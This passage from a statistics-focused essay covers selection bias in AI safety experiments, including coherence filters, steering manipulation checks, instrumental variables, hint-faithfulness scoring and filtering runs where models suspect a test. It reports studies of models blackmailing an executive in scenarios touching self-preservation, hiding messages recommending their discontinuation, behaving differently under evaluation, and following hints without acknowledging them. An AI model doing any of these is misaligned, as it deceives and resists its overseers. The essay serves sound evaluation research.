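The judge may also mistake misalignment for incoherence. Gupta and colleagues prompted it to ignore human values when scoring coherence, but to reserve a score of 100 for answers with no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. A model that suddenly claims to be a dictator could seem confused and lose coherence points for the behaviour the study is meant to detect. Researchers could check for this by having people read a sample of the rejected answers from each model.

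Nadaf also uses a measure that needs no coherence filter. It takes 195 pairs of prewritten answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and calculates how much more probability the model assigns to the misaligned answer. Every model gets a score on every pair, even if its own writing is incoherent. But the score measures the model's response to text it didn't write, and it can rise for reasons other than misalignment. It rose by 39.5 units after training on insecure code, but also by 35.0 after training on similar code presented as teaching material.

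### Reporting incoherence as a result

Researchers can avoid choosing between the denominators by sorting all answers into three groups. For the two models that Gupta and colleagues trained, the shares are:

| | Unpopular tastes | Manure and stool samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and misaligned | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| Coherent and not misaligned | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| Incoherent | 23.5% | 13.4% |

The models differ most in coherence, which neither misalignment rate shows on its own. As with refusal rates, the difference in each row is an ITT effect, here the effect of choosing one training dataset over the other. Readers can also calculate either misalignment rate from the table.

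Nadaf reports coherence and the rate under both denominators for every condition. Papers should also publish the results for each question, as with refusals, and report how many answers they removed for containing code, refusing, or staying on the training subject. To compare rates across papers, readers also need to know which judge the researchers used and whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

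## Analysing only the runs in which steering worked

A coherence filter drops answers that are hard to interpret. Researchers who steer models may also want to drop readable answers because the model didn't take on the intended trait. The best argument for doing so is that they often want to know how a model behaves in some internal state, such as a persona or a belief, and have no interest in the steering vector or prompt used to induce it. A run in which the model never entered that state therefore seems irrelevant.

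### The effect of a state

Psychologists can't assign internal states either. In an example from *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, a researcher who studies anxiety can only show participants a scary film or threaten them with electric shocks, and some may find the film silly.

One such state in a language model is the belief that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) locates activations associated with this belief and steers several models towards or away from it. Steering changed how the models responded to harmful requests and how far they conformed to stereotypes, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. A model may suspect a test without any steering, so readers will mostly want to know how the suspicion affects behaviour, and will care about the steering vector only as a way of finding out.

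The ITT effect doesn't measure that. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks*, a 2025 article in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, points out that the ITT estimate is usually biased for the effect of the state, and that the bias can go in either direction. A simple formula shows why. If steering never pulls a run out of the state, then:

ITT effect = direct effect of steering + (share of runs that steering moves into the state × effect of the state on those runs)

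The ITT effect can be smaller or larger than the effect of the state. If steering moves 30 percent of runs into a state that raises the outcome by 20 points, and has no direct effect, the ITT effect is only 6 points. A direct effect of 20 points would raise it to 26. The ITT effect can also be too large without a direct effect. Suppose no run is in the state without steering, and steering moves half of them into it. If the state adds 20 points in that half but would subtract 10 in the other, the ITT effect is 10 points, while the average effect of the state over all runs is 5.

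The article accepts that the ITT estimate is conservative under fairly strict assumptions, but objects to the common practice of presenting it as the effect of the state without asking whether those assumptions hold.

### Why the successful runs don't show it

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards a reckless persona to test whether recklessness makes its answers more harmful. Each answer's harmfulness is scored from 0 to 100, and a judge correctly identifies whether each answer, steered or not, shows the persona. Steering affects harmfulness only by making the model reckless.

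| Group | Share of runs | Harmfulness without steering | Harmfulness with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-passers | 10% | 70 | 70 |
| Treatment-only passers | 30% | 30 | 50 |
| Never-passers | 60% | 10 | 10 |

Steering raises the share of reckless runs from 10 to 40 percent and average harmfulness from 22 to 28. In the runs that steering makes reckless, the persona raises harmfulness by an average of 20 points. If the researcher keeps only the steered runs that pass the manipulation check and compares them with all unsteered runs, the difference is 55 − 22 = 33 points. If the researcher filters both arms, the difference is 55 − 70 = −15 points, because the only unsteered runs that pass are the 10 percent in which the model was reckless without steering.

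These numbers assume that the model was already more harmful on prompts where it is easy to steer. Real prompts may follow another pattern, but whether steering works is not purely random. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built from pairs of activations, one with a behaviour and one without it. It finds that when the differences within the pairs point in similar directions, the vector has larger effects and fewer prompts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

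Steering success also depends on the target behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had a judge score how well it showed each one. Personality traits averaged 90.8 out of 100, but public figures such as Marie Curie averaged 51.4. If a researcher pooled all 50 behaviours and kept the successes, personality traits would be overrepresented in the steered arm. This would be hard to adjust for in advance, because Bas and Novak found that success was almost unrelated to what seems a natural predictor, the size of the activation difference between positive and negative examples.

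Keeping only successful runs is less of a problem when researchers are building a treatment than when they are measuring its effect. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trains small modules to imitate how a steering prompt changes a model's activations. Its procedure can restrict the training data to coherent responses that show the intended trait. This filter affects what the module learns, but a later test of the module can still include every run on new prompts.

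### Choosing strengths and trained models

Filtering on success also distorts comparisons between steering strengths. Suppose a stronger vector makes the model reckless on two thirds of the prompts where the weaker one failed, and raises harmfulness on those prompts from 10 to 30. Average harmfulness over all runs rises from 28 to 36. Among successful runs, it falls from 55 to 42.5, because the average now includes many milder answers. A researcher who looked only at successful runs would conclude that stronger steering made the model safer.

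Another approach is to try several strengths on each prompt and keep the first that works. The most resistant prompts then get the strongest vectors, so the researcher can't separate the effect of the strength from the effect of the prompt.

Choosing one strength on separate prompts is safer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, chose the task, layer and strength for each model on calibration data, then ran their comparison on 64 new prompts. Because they had picked settings in which steering worked well, they present the results as evidence about how steering works when it is effective, and make no claim about how often that happens.

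Some experiments need a model that has learned a particular trait from training. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tests whether a steering vector can stop a model from behaving differently under evaluation. The test only works on a model that does behave differently, so the researchers trained one, partly on documents saying that it writes Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment.

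Keeping only the models that pass the check is a mistake if the aim is to estimate the trait's effect. Suppose a team fine-tunes ten models to be sycophantic, and the trait takes hold only in the four that trained longest. If longer training also weakened their refusals, those four would comply with more harmful requests than the original model even if sycophancy had no effect on compliance. Training every model until it passes the check has a similar flaw, because the models that are slowest to acquire the trait get the most training. Control models trained equally long on neutral data would help, but they can't correct for differences between models that acquire a trait easily and models that don't.

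### Dividing by the change in the check

*On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* recommends instrumental variables as a complement to the ITT analysis. The method keeps every run and uses random assignment twice, to measure how much steering changes the outcome and how much it changes the check:

effect of the state = effect of steering on the outcome / effect of steering on the pass rate

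In the example, this gives 6 / (0.40 − 0.10) = 20, which is correct for the treatment-only passers. The estimate does not cover the 60 percent of runs that never became reckless or the 10 percent that were reckless in both arms.

Economists use this method when they can't assign the cause they want to study. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) discusses one application in which the instrument is eligibility for the Vietnam-era draft and the cause of interest is being a veteran. Eligibility affected whether men served, much as steering affects whether a model is reckless.

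As in medical trials, the method works only if the treatment affects the outcome solely through the state. This condition is called the exclusion restriction. Suppose steering also adds 3 points of harmfulness to every run, whether or not the model becomes reckless. If the outcome still rises by 6, only 3 of those points come from the persona, and its true effect is 3 / 0.30 = 10. The researcher would see the same pass rates and ITT effect, and would still calculate 20.

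The error equals the direct effect divided by the change in the pass rate, so it is larger when steering is weak. If steering had raised the pass rate by 5 percentage points, a direct effect of 3 points would add 60 points to the estimate. As Aronow and colleagues note, researchers can't verify the method's assumptions directly from the data or, in general, guarantee them through experimental design.

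Anti-steerable prompts break a second assumption, that steering never takes a run out of the state. Suppose steering makes the model reckless in 35 percent of runs and stops it from being reckless in another 5 percent, so the pass rate still rises by 30 points. If recklessness raises the outcome by 20 points in the first group and 80 in the second, the ITT effect is 0.35 × 20 − 0.05 × 80 = 3 points. The ratio is 3 / 0.30 = 10 points, which is lower than the effect in either group.

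When the ITT effect is zero, the ratio is also zero, so dividing can't turn a null result into a positive one. The 2025 article applies the method to a large replication of ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it afterwards. Critics had objected that the manipulation was only partly effective, but the instrumental variable analysis accounted for this and still supported the null result.

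However, dividing increases the uncertainty. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment on wagers, steering raised the share of "realized" answers by only 5.8 percentage points. Dividing by 0.058 would make the interval around any effect on the wager about 17 times as wide. A null result from such weak steering is therefore compatible with a large effect of the state.

### Errors in the check

A judge that makes mistakes can also bias the ratio. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (Jiang and Ding, 2019) shows that random misclassification of the state pushes the estimate away from zero. Suppose the judge recognises 80 percent of reckless runs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The measured pass rates are then 17 percent without steering and 38 percent with it. The difference shrinks from 30 points to 21, so the estimate rises from 20 to about 29.

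This result assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both arms. That assumption fails if steering changes how a model sounds without changing the state, as may have happened when Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector produced more forgiving text but less forgiving choices. The measured change in the check would then be too large, which would make the ratio too small.

Turning a graded score into a pass or fail causes a further problem, which Marshall (2016) analyses in *Coarsening Bias*. Suppose each point of recklessness on a 100-point scale adds half a point of harm, and steering raises every run's recklessness by 20 points, so harm rises by 10 points. If steering moves only a fifth of the runs across the cut-off, dividing the rise in harm by the rise in the pass rate gives 10 / 0.20 = 50, even though each run became only 10 points more harmful. The ratio is too large because the extra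 harm from the other four fifths is included in the numerator, but those runs don't add to the rise in the pass rate. Dividing by the average change in the recklessness score avoids this, giving 10 / 20 = 0.5 points of harm per point of recklessness.

### What else steering changes

According to *Making inferential leaps*, a good manipulation should change the intended construct "and only that construct". Steering vectors often fail this standard. Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with around 80 and 88 for prompting. The low steering scores may be partly due to very strong vectors. But if an answer drifts away from a harmful request, it can become less harmful without any change in the model's persona.

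Weaker steering reduces these side effects but also the change in the state. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of controlling two Gemma 2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning. They measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Stronger expression of the target concept generally came with more damage elsewhere. No activation-steering method expressed the target more strongly than the best prompting method without causing more side effects overall.

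This makes it hard to get a good instrumental variable estimate. Weak steering gives a small denominator, which magnifies any direct effect, and strong steering is likely to make the direct effect larger. Some of the side effects, such as changes in bias and in responses to jailbreaks, are also the outcomes that safety researchers most often study.

A vector's effect on behaviour may also have little to do with its label. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions, each scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. The labelled vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 units. None of the random directions shifted it that much, but 5 percent shifted it by at least 2.35 units, more than half the labelled vector's effect.

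Luo and colleagues also built comparison vectors from the original examples by randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of 320 had a larger effect than the real vector. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, so they are poor evidence that an unrelated direction works equally well.

Shih and colleagues found that models differ in how much the effect of steering depends on the particular vector used. They gave each model examples of a simple task with the answers shuffled, then used a vector to restore the correct behaviour. For comparison, they replaced the model's activations at the steered layer and all later ones with its activations from an unshuffled prompt. In Llama, a vector for translating English into Spanish produced 82 percent of the improvement achieved by this replacement, while equally large vectors in four other directions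 produced at most 9 percent. In Qwen, a vector for putting verbs into the past tense produced 54 percent, but an equally large vector for a different task produced over 60 percent.

These vectors were also 77 times as large as the typical difference between the shuffled and unshuffled activations at that point in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. When scaled down to that typical size, they produced less than 2 percent of the improvement, and copying in the real activation at that one layer did no better. The steered models therefore gave better answers without recreating the usual activation there. The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, so the relevant state could still be spread over several layers or form later.

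Steering and prompting may also induce a trait in different ways. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some words and barely at others, whereas common steering methods change them equally strongly at every word. A steered model and a prompted model can therefore pass the same manipulation check without being in the same state.

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues did change a state that the model then used. They trained models to track a position through a series of moves and write down each step. They then edited the internal record of one part of the current position, but not the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited position in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another. When they changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match. A check like this is much more convincing than a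 judge's rating, but it requires knowing exactly what a model in the intended state should do next, which is rarely possible for a persona.

Comparison vectors can give a rough estimate of the direct effect. If a random vector raised harmfulness by 3 points without making the model more reckless, a researcher could subtract those 3 points before dividing, which gives 10 in the example. This works only if both vectors have the same side effects. A more cautious approach is to report the answer for several possible direct effects: 20 for no direct effect, 10 for 3 points, and 0 for 6 points.

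### Persona prompts and the traits they don't name

Prompts can have side effects as well. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) gave three models descriptions of someone high or low in one of six personality traits. The personas changed the general tone of the models' writing, but rarely had a reliable effect on the gaps in tone between demographic groups. When the models filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire, 15 times per condition, the prompts also changed scores on traits they didn't name. The wording alone could cause this. For instance, the prompt for low honesty describes someone who flatters others and breaks rules for profit, which may influence answers about other traits.

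Some prompts moved their target trait much further than others. Feng and colleagues adjusted for this with a ratio:

dose-adjusted change = change in another trait / change in the target trait

They measured both changes relative to the same model without a persona, in standard deviations of 25,914 people's scores. They compared each ratio with the relationship between the same two traits among those people. The calculation has the same form as an instrumental variable estimate, but they don't interpret it as the effect of one trait on another. They are right not to, because a prompt can change both traits at once.

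The models' traits varied together in a less human-like way when the prompt asked for a high level of a trait than when it asked for a low level. The average error rose from 0.34 for low personas to 0.69 for high ones in GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.30 to 0.37 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the prompt for high Conscientiousness moved the trait by only 0.008 standard deviations. Feng and colleagues had decided in advance not to calculate a ratio if the change was 0.05 or less, so they excluded this condition.

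They handled refusals separately. Without a persona, LLaMA refused 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items. The researchers left these answers missing and dropped any questionnaire in which a trait had fewer than 14 valid answers out of 16, which left 10 of the 15 questionnaires. The runs with high personas contained no refusals, so refusals in those runs can't explain the missing ratio.

Dropping a third of the baseline questionnaires is still a form of filtering, and it could affect every LLaMA ratio because they all use that baseline. It is reassuring that leaving out individual baseline questionnaires didn't change the general pattern, but this doesn't show how the five excluded ones would have affected it.

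### When the denominator is close to zero

The ratio for high Conscientiousness would have been almost meaningless. If another trait had moved by 0.1 standard deviations, dividing by 0.008 would give 12.5, while dividing by 0.05 would give 2. The 95 percent interval for the change in Conscientiousness ran from −0.264 to 0.291. For the same 0.1 movement, any ratio above about 0.34 or below about −0.38 would fit that interval, so even the sign of the ratio would be uncertain.

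Some of the ratios that passed the screen were also imprecise. For high Openness, LLaMA's average error was 1.69, with an interval from 1.05 to 4.49, while GPT-4o-mini's was 1.00, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.04.

Excluding the weakest cases makes the results easier to read, but it also changes which traits they describe. Conscientiousness was atypical in GPT-4o-mini, with the largest error of any trait under the high prompt and the smallest under the low prompt. Leaving it out of that model's averages would reduce the gap between high and low personas from 0.35 to 0.21.

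Feng and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by removing Conscientiousness from both sides of the LLaMA comparison. This raised the average error for low personas from 0.45 over six traits to 0.51 over the remaining five, compared with 0.87 for high personas. Both averages then cover the same traits, but they include only traits on which LLaMA responded to the high prompt. Another analysis, which didn't divide by the change in the target trait, found the same difference between high and low personas. It supports the finding more strongly because it doesn't depend on a stable denominator.

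Economists often apply a similar screen, trusting an estimate only when there is clear evidence that the instrument changed the cause of interest, such as an F-statistic above 10. Angrist and Kolesár show that this screening makes the bias worse and the confidence intervals misleading. A weak treatment is most likely to pass the screen when chance has exaggerated its effect on the state, and the same chance variation can distort the outcome. For example, if the steered arm happens to contain more prompts on which the model is reckless anyway, both the pass rate and harmfulness will look higher. A steering study that reports only the behaviours whose trait scores clearly moved runs the same risk.

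Without the screen, a weak treatment usually produces a very wide confidence interval, so readers can see that they shouldn't rely on the estimate. Angrist and Kolesár find that these intervals are reliable in most economic applications with one instrument. They also find that screening only on whether the estimated effect on the state has the expected sign roughly halves the median bias without making the intervals less reliable.

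LLaMA's change of 0.008 had the expected sign, so it would have passed that screen, but its ratios would still have been too unstable to include in an average over six traits. Researchers can report the change in the target trait separately from the changes in the other traits, so that they don't have to either drop such a case or let it dominate the average.

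## Selecting runs by hint use or by remarks in the reasoning

A hint in a prompt, like a steering vector, changes some answers and not others. The hint filter keeps only the runs in which the answer changed. It comes from tests of whether a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) is faithful, meaning that it shows what determined the answer. Researchers ask each question with and without a hint, usually one that points to a wrong answer, and count a run as influenced if the model switches to the hinted answer. The faithfulness score is the share of influenced runs in which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

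Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". DeepSeek-R1 is trained to reason at length. When this hint changed its answer, its reasoning described the professor's influence 59 percent of the time. The figure was 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Switching to the hinted answer is a manipulation check, because the hint is meant to cause it and researchers observe it after giving the hint. They can't ignore the check when scoring whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence, because a run that didn't switch has no influence to acknowledge. But filtering on switching can bias comparisons between models, or before and after training, because the treatment is then the choice of model, which affects which runs switch.

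### Twelve models and twelve sets of questions

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions from a broad set of exam questions and from graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer before, and an answer key obtained without authorization. On average, the share of answers influenced by the hints ranged from 20.2 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

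A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then classified the reasoning in 69.7 percent of 10,276 influenced runs as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Every model saw the same questions, but each score covers only the questions on which that model switched. Suppose two models acknowledge the hint in 90 percent of their switches on hard questions and 40 percent of their switches on easy ones. The first switches on 40 hard questions and 10 easy ones, so it scores (36 + 4) / 50 = 80 percent. The second switches on 40 of each, so it scores (36 + 16) / 80 = 65 percent. The second looks less faithful only because hints sway it on more of the easy questions.

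Discussing a hint may also help a model reject it. Suppose that on 100 questions a model discusses the hint in 60 runs and follows it in 40 of those. In another 20 runs it follows the hint without mentioning it. Its score, the share of hint-following runs that mention the hint, is 40/60, or 67 percent. Training then teaches it to reject more of the hints it discusses, so that it follows only 10 of the 60. The score falls to 10/30, or 33 percent, although the model still follows the hint without mentioning it in 20 runs.

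In this example, the share of all hinted runs with unacknowledged influence would stay at 20 percent. For Young's models, multiplying the influence rate by the unacknowledged share gives only a rough estimate of this figure, because the influence rates include a sixth hint, a reordering of the options, which the judge did not score.

| Model | Influenced, share of hinted runs | Acknowledged, share of influenced runs | Influenced without acknowledgment, share of hinted runs |
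|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 10.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | 16.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 13.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 5.4% |

Seed-1.6-Flash has the lowest faithfulness score of all 12 models, but it follows hints without acknowledging them about as often as Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 have similar faithfulness scores, but DeepSeek-R1 follows hints without acknowledging them nearly twice as often. A model can improve on the last column by ignoring hints, so the column doesn't measure openness alone.

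The scores also depend on the judge. The overall score rose to 82.6 percent with a second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other judge models. Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first, although Young considers the ranking of models stable across the two methods.

### Where the acknowledgment appears

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both the reasoning, which users often don't see, and the final answer for hint-related keywords. The paper covers 10,506 influenced runs, slightly more than before, mainly because it includes the reordered options.

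| Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the answer | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss most of the acknowledgments. Models aren't necessarily concealing the hint, though. When GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint about what an automated grader expected, its answer was nearly always a single letter, which left no room for an acknowledgment. The keyword search can also produce false positives, since the keywords include "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in long reasoning about something else. Running the same search on the unhinted runs would show how often that happens.

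Young points out that these shares describe only influenced responses. Models that were influenced more often therefore count for more. Qwen3.5-27B supplied 1,324 of the runs and MiniMax-M2.5 only 565, though both faced the same hints. The weighting matters little here, since counting every model equally would raise the share with keywords only in the reasoning from 55.4 to 58.4 percent.

This share differs too much between models for selection to explain easily. It was 94.7 percent of the 757 influenced runs for Step-3.5-Flash, but only 19.6 percent of the influenced runs, or about 260 runs, for Qwen3.5-27B. If the hints that influenced Step-3.5-Flash also influenced Qwen3.5-27B on the same questions, Qwen3.5-27B's share on those questions could be at most about 34 percent (260/757).

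The smaller gap between two DeepSeek models is less reliable. Young interprets the rise in faithfulness from 74.8 percent in DeepSeek-R1 to 89.9 percent in the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as a sign that training has improved. But the professor's opinion accounts for about 27 percent of DeepSeek-R1's influenced runs and 9 percent of the newer model's, and models acknowledged this hint in only 53.9 percent of the runs it influenced. If both models acknowledged each hint at its average rate across all models, the difference in this hint's share would alone produce between three and four points of the 15-point rise.

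### Switches that happen by chance

Some answers that change after a hint would have changed without it. Chua and Evans found that randomness or small changes in the prompt made models switch answers about 1 to 5 percent of the time, even at the least random output setting. The hints they studied moved the reasoning models' answers in roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases, so chance could account for a noticeable part of the switches.

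Suppose that 5 percent of answers would move to the hinted option anyway. Two models acknowledge 80 percent of the switches that the hint caused and, correctly, none of the chance switches. If the first model switches on 20 percent of questions, the hint caused 15 of those 20 points, and the model scores 0.8 × 15/20 = 60 percent. If the second switches on 45 percent, it scores 0.8 × 40/45 = 71 percent. The models are equally faithful, but the one that follows hints more often gets the better score. In general:

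score = acknowledgment rate for hint-driven switches × (1 − chance rate / switch rate)

Researchers who know the chance rate can divide the score by the bracketed term to recover the acknowledgment rate. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the chance rate is unknown. If it were 5 percent, the corrected scores would be about 97 percent for MiniMax-M2.5, 77 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 51 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash. The gap between the first two would grow from 5 points to 20, but Seed-1.6-Flash would remain far behind. These figures assume the same chance rate for all three models, and a model that is often unsure of its answers probably has a higher one.

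The gap Chua and Evans found between 59 and 7 percent is also too large for accidental switches to explain. If half of the weaker model's switches had been accidental, correcting for them would raise its score only to 14 percent.

The correction fails if a judge counts chance switches as acknowledged, which can happen when the reasoning mentions the professor in passing. Chua and Evans therefore told their judge to require a statement that the hint had changed the answer. They also measured precision, which falls when a model credits the hint in runs where its answer didn't switch. The reasoning models still did better on a score that combined precision with the original measure.

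### Sampling each question many times

A single unhinted run is not enough to estimate how likely a model was to give the hinted answer without the hint. If the model gives that answer in 30 of 100 unhinted runs and 60 of 100 hinted ones, the hint accounts for about half of the 60, but researchers can't tell which runs those are.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, estimated these probabilities by asking a small reasoning model each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. This is much more reliable than using one run, but some ineffective hints could still pass. If the true share were 20 percent with or without the hint, chance would produce an increase of more than 10 points on about one question in 25. Researchers can keep these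 chance increases from biasing the measured effect by choosing the questions with one set of samples and measuring the effect with another.

For each question, Macar and colleagues picked a run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its reasoning up to a given sentence into a prompt that contained no hint, had the model continue from there 100 times, and repeated this for every sentence. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the rise was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint slightly influences many small decisions in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall.

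The choice of runs could produce some of that rise, because reasoning that ended in a certain answer will tend to lead back to it, even if there was never a hint. A fair comparison would copy reasoning from unhinted runs that happened to reach the same answer. Another of their results doesn't depend on this choice. Across all their runs, the word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30 percent less often with the hint.

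Resampling can also test whether a stated reason matters. In a scenario where models sometimes blackmail an executive, Macar and colleagues removed sentences about self-preservation and regenerated the rest of the reasoning, again removing the idea if it came back. The decision to blackmail hardly changed. Resampling is better than comparing runs with and without such sentences, which may differ in many other ways. However, their main measure uses only continuations in which the idea never returned, so it filters on text written after the intervention. They also started from runs that ended in blackmail, so the result doesn't cover runs in which a concern for survival might have led the model not to blackmail.

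These methods reduce the effect of chance, but two models can still switch answers on different questions. Researchers can limit a comparison to the questions and hints that changed both models' answers, though this discards many runs.

### Runs in which the model suspects a test

Safety researchers often place a model in a staged scenario, and the model sometimes remarks in its reasoning that the situation may be a test. The treatment can affect whether the model makes this remark, so dropping the runs that contain it can bias the estimated treatment effect. Researchers may still want to drop them because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

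In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) estimated how features of a scenario affected the odds that three Claude 4.5 models would make a remark about testing. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They randomly varied 12 features, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with the humans' goals and whether anyone would review its actions. A goal conflict or a threat to the model changed the odds of a remark by a factor of two at most, less than they had expected. Human review and whether the unwanted action would succeed had effects of similar size.

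Doubling the odds of a remark is enough to cause bias. For example, selecting runs by their remarks would bias the comparison if a goal conflict had no effect on misbehaviour but raised the share of runs with a remark from a third to a half, and the model behaved better in the kinds of run where it tends to suspect a test.

| Kind of run | Runs per arm | Misbehaviour in either arm | No conflict | Conflict |
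|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark in either arm | 300 | 5% | dropped | dropped |
| Remark only with a conflict | 150 | 10% | kept | dropped |
| No remark in either arm | 450 | 20% | kept | kept |

Over all 900 runs, the model misbehaves 13.3 percent of the time in both arms. After filtering, the rate is 17.5 percent without a conflict and 20 percent with one, so the conflict appears to cause misbehaviour. The 2.5-point error is small in this example, but it would matter a great deal for many of the behaviours that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, which occurred in only a few percent of runs.

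They kept runs with remarks about testing in their main analysis. They lost about 6 percent of runs to technical errors, but over 95 percent of the error messages came from outside infrastructure, and they expect most of these runs failed before the model had written anything. The model's behaviour could hardly have affected which runs were lost this way, but excluding runs for remarks about testing would have meant selecting on that behaviour.

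Other treatments also change how often remarks appear. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, removing instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness of testing, even in capable models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Bharadwaj and Kirk of successive training stages of OLMo-3. Remarks were rare after the first stage, then much more common, then less common, then more common again. Dropping runs with remarks would therefore remove very different shares of the data at different stages.

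### What a missing remark means

Dropping runs with remarks about testing can also leave runs in which the model suspected a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints to Python code more often under evaluation than in deployment. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable remark about testing was left. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often under evaluation, and a smaller one 65.3 points more often. The result shows that a model can act on such a distinction without mentioning it, but because the researchers trained this behaviour in, it doesn't show how often ordinary models do so.

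Runs that contain a remark can also differ greatly from each other. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A treatment could therefore change which runs a filter keeps by shifting the balance between the two kinds of remark, even if the total number of remarks stays the same.

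This gap doesn't show that the remarks affected compliance, since a more alarming request could prompt both a remark about boundaries and a refusal. Adding the remark to a regression wouldn't establish causation either. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the remark's effect on misbehaviour with a regression that held all 12 features constant, but found that their data provided no strong evidence. Even a precise estimate could have reflected something else about the runs where the model became suspicious.

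*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) has the same problem as Han's regression on answer length. Instructions to reason made capable models do worse on problems with unknown probabilities, but the effect changed sign when the analysis used the number of reasoning steps the models wrote instead of the length they were assigned.

Researchers can get better evidence by inserting or removing the remark themselves, but results so far are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one team that found little effect on benchmark behaviour in open-weight reasoning models, and another that found the remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. The method of insertion may matter. When Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences to a model's reasoning, handwritten sentences had little effect, while sentences the model had generated at that point sometimes stopped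 the blackmail entirely. A weak result from a handwritten remark could therefore understate the effect of a spontaneous one.

### Describing one model in one condition

As with coherent answers, a share calculated from selected runs still validly describes one model in one condition. Someone who plans to monitor DeepSeek-R1's reasoning can use its faithfulness score, as long as they remember that some of the switches probably happened by chance.

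The same is true of remarks about testing. In one scenario, where the model managed a company's email, Järviniemi and colleagues found misbehaviour in 6 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's runs and remarks about testing in 69 percent of the runs they checked for them. The rate of misbehaviour among runs without a remark could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent. Reporting that rate would show whether the low overall rate depends on runs in which the model suspected a test.

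## Screening before treatment and counting every assigned run

Researchers can leave units out of an experiment without biasing the comparison if they decide which ones to exclude before assigning the treatment. Survey researchers do this because many people skim online questionnaires. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, proposed that every participant first read a "mock vignette", a short text resembling the one used in the experiment, and answer a factual question about it. Researchers randomize participants afterwards, so the treatment can't affect who answers correctly. In one of their studies, everyone read about scientific publishing before taking part in an experiment on who deserves welfare.

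Kane and colleagues repeated several published experiments with samples of US adults and consistently found stronger effects among people who did well on the mock question.

Some people read the first text carefully and then skim the second. The researcher has to keep them, because dropping them would bring back the selection bias. The mock question identifies people who are likely to pay attention, and the experiment estimates the effect of assigning the treatment to those people.

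### Choosing prompts by their baseline behaviour

In an experiment on a model, the researcher can run every prompt once without the treatment, keep the prompts that pass the check, and then draw fresh samples from those prompts for both arms. Reusing the baseline samples as the control arm saves money, but it can produce an apparent effect even when the treatment has none.

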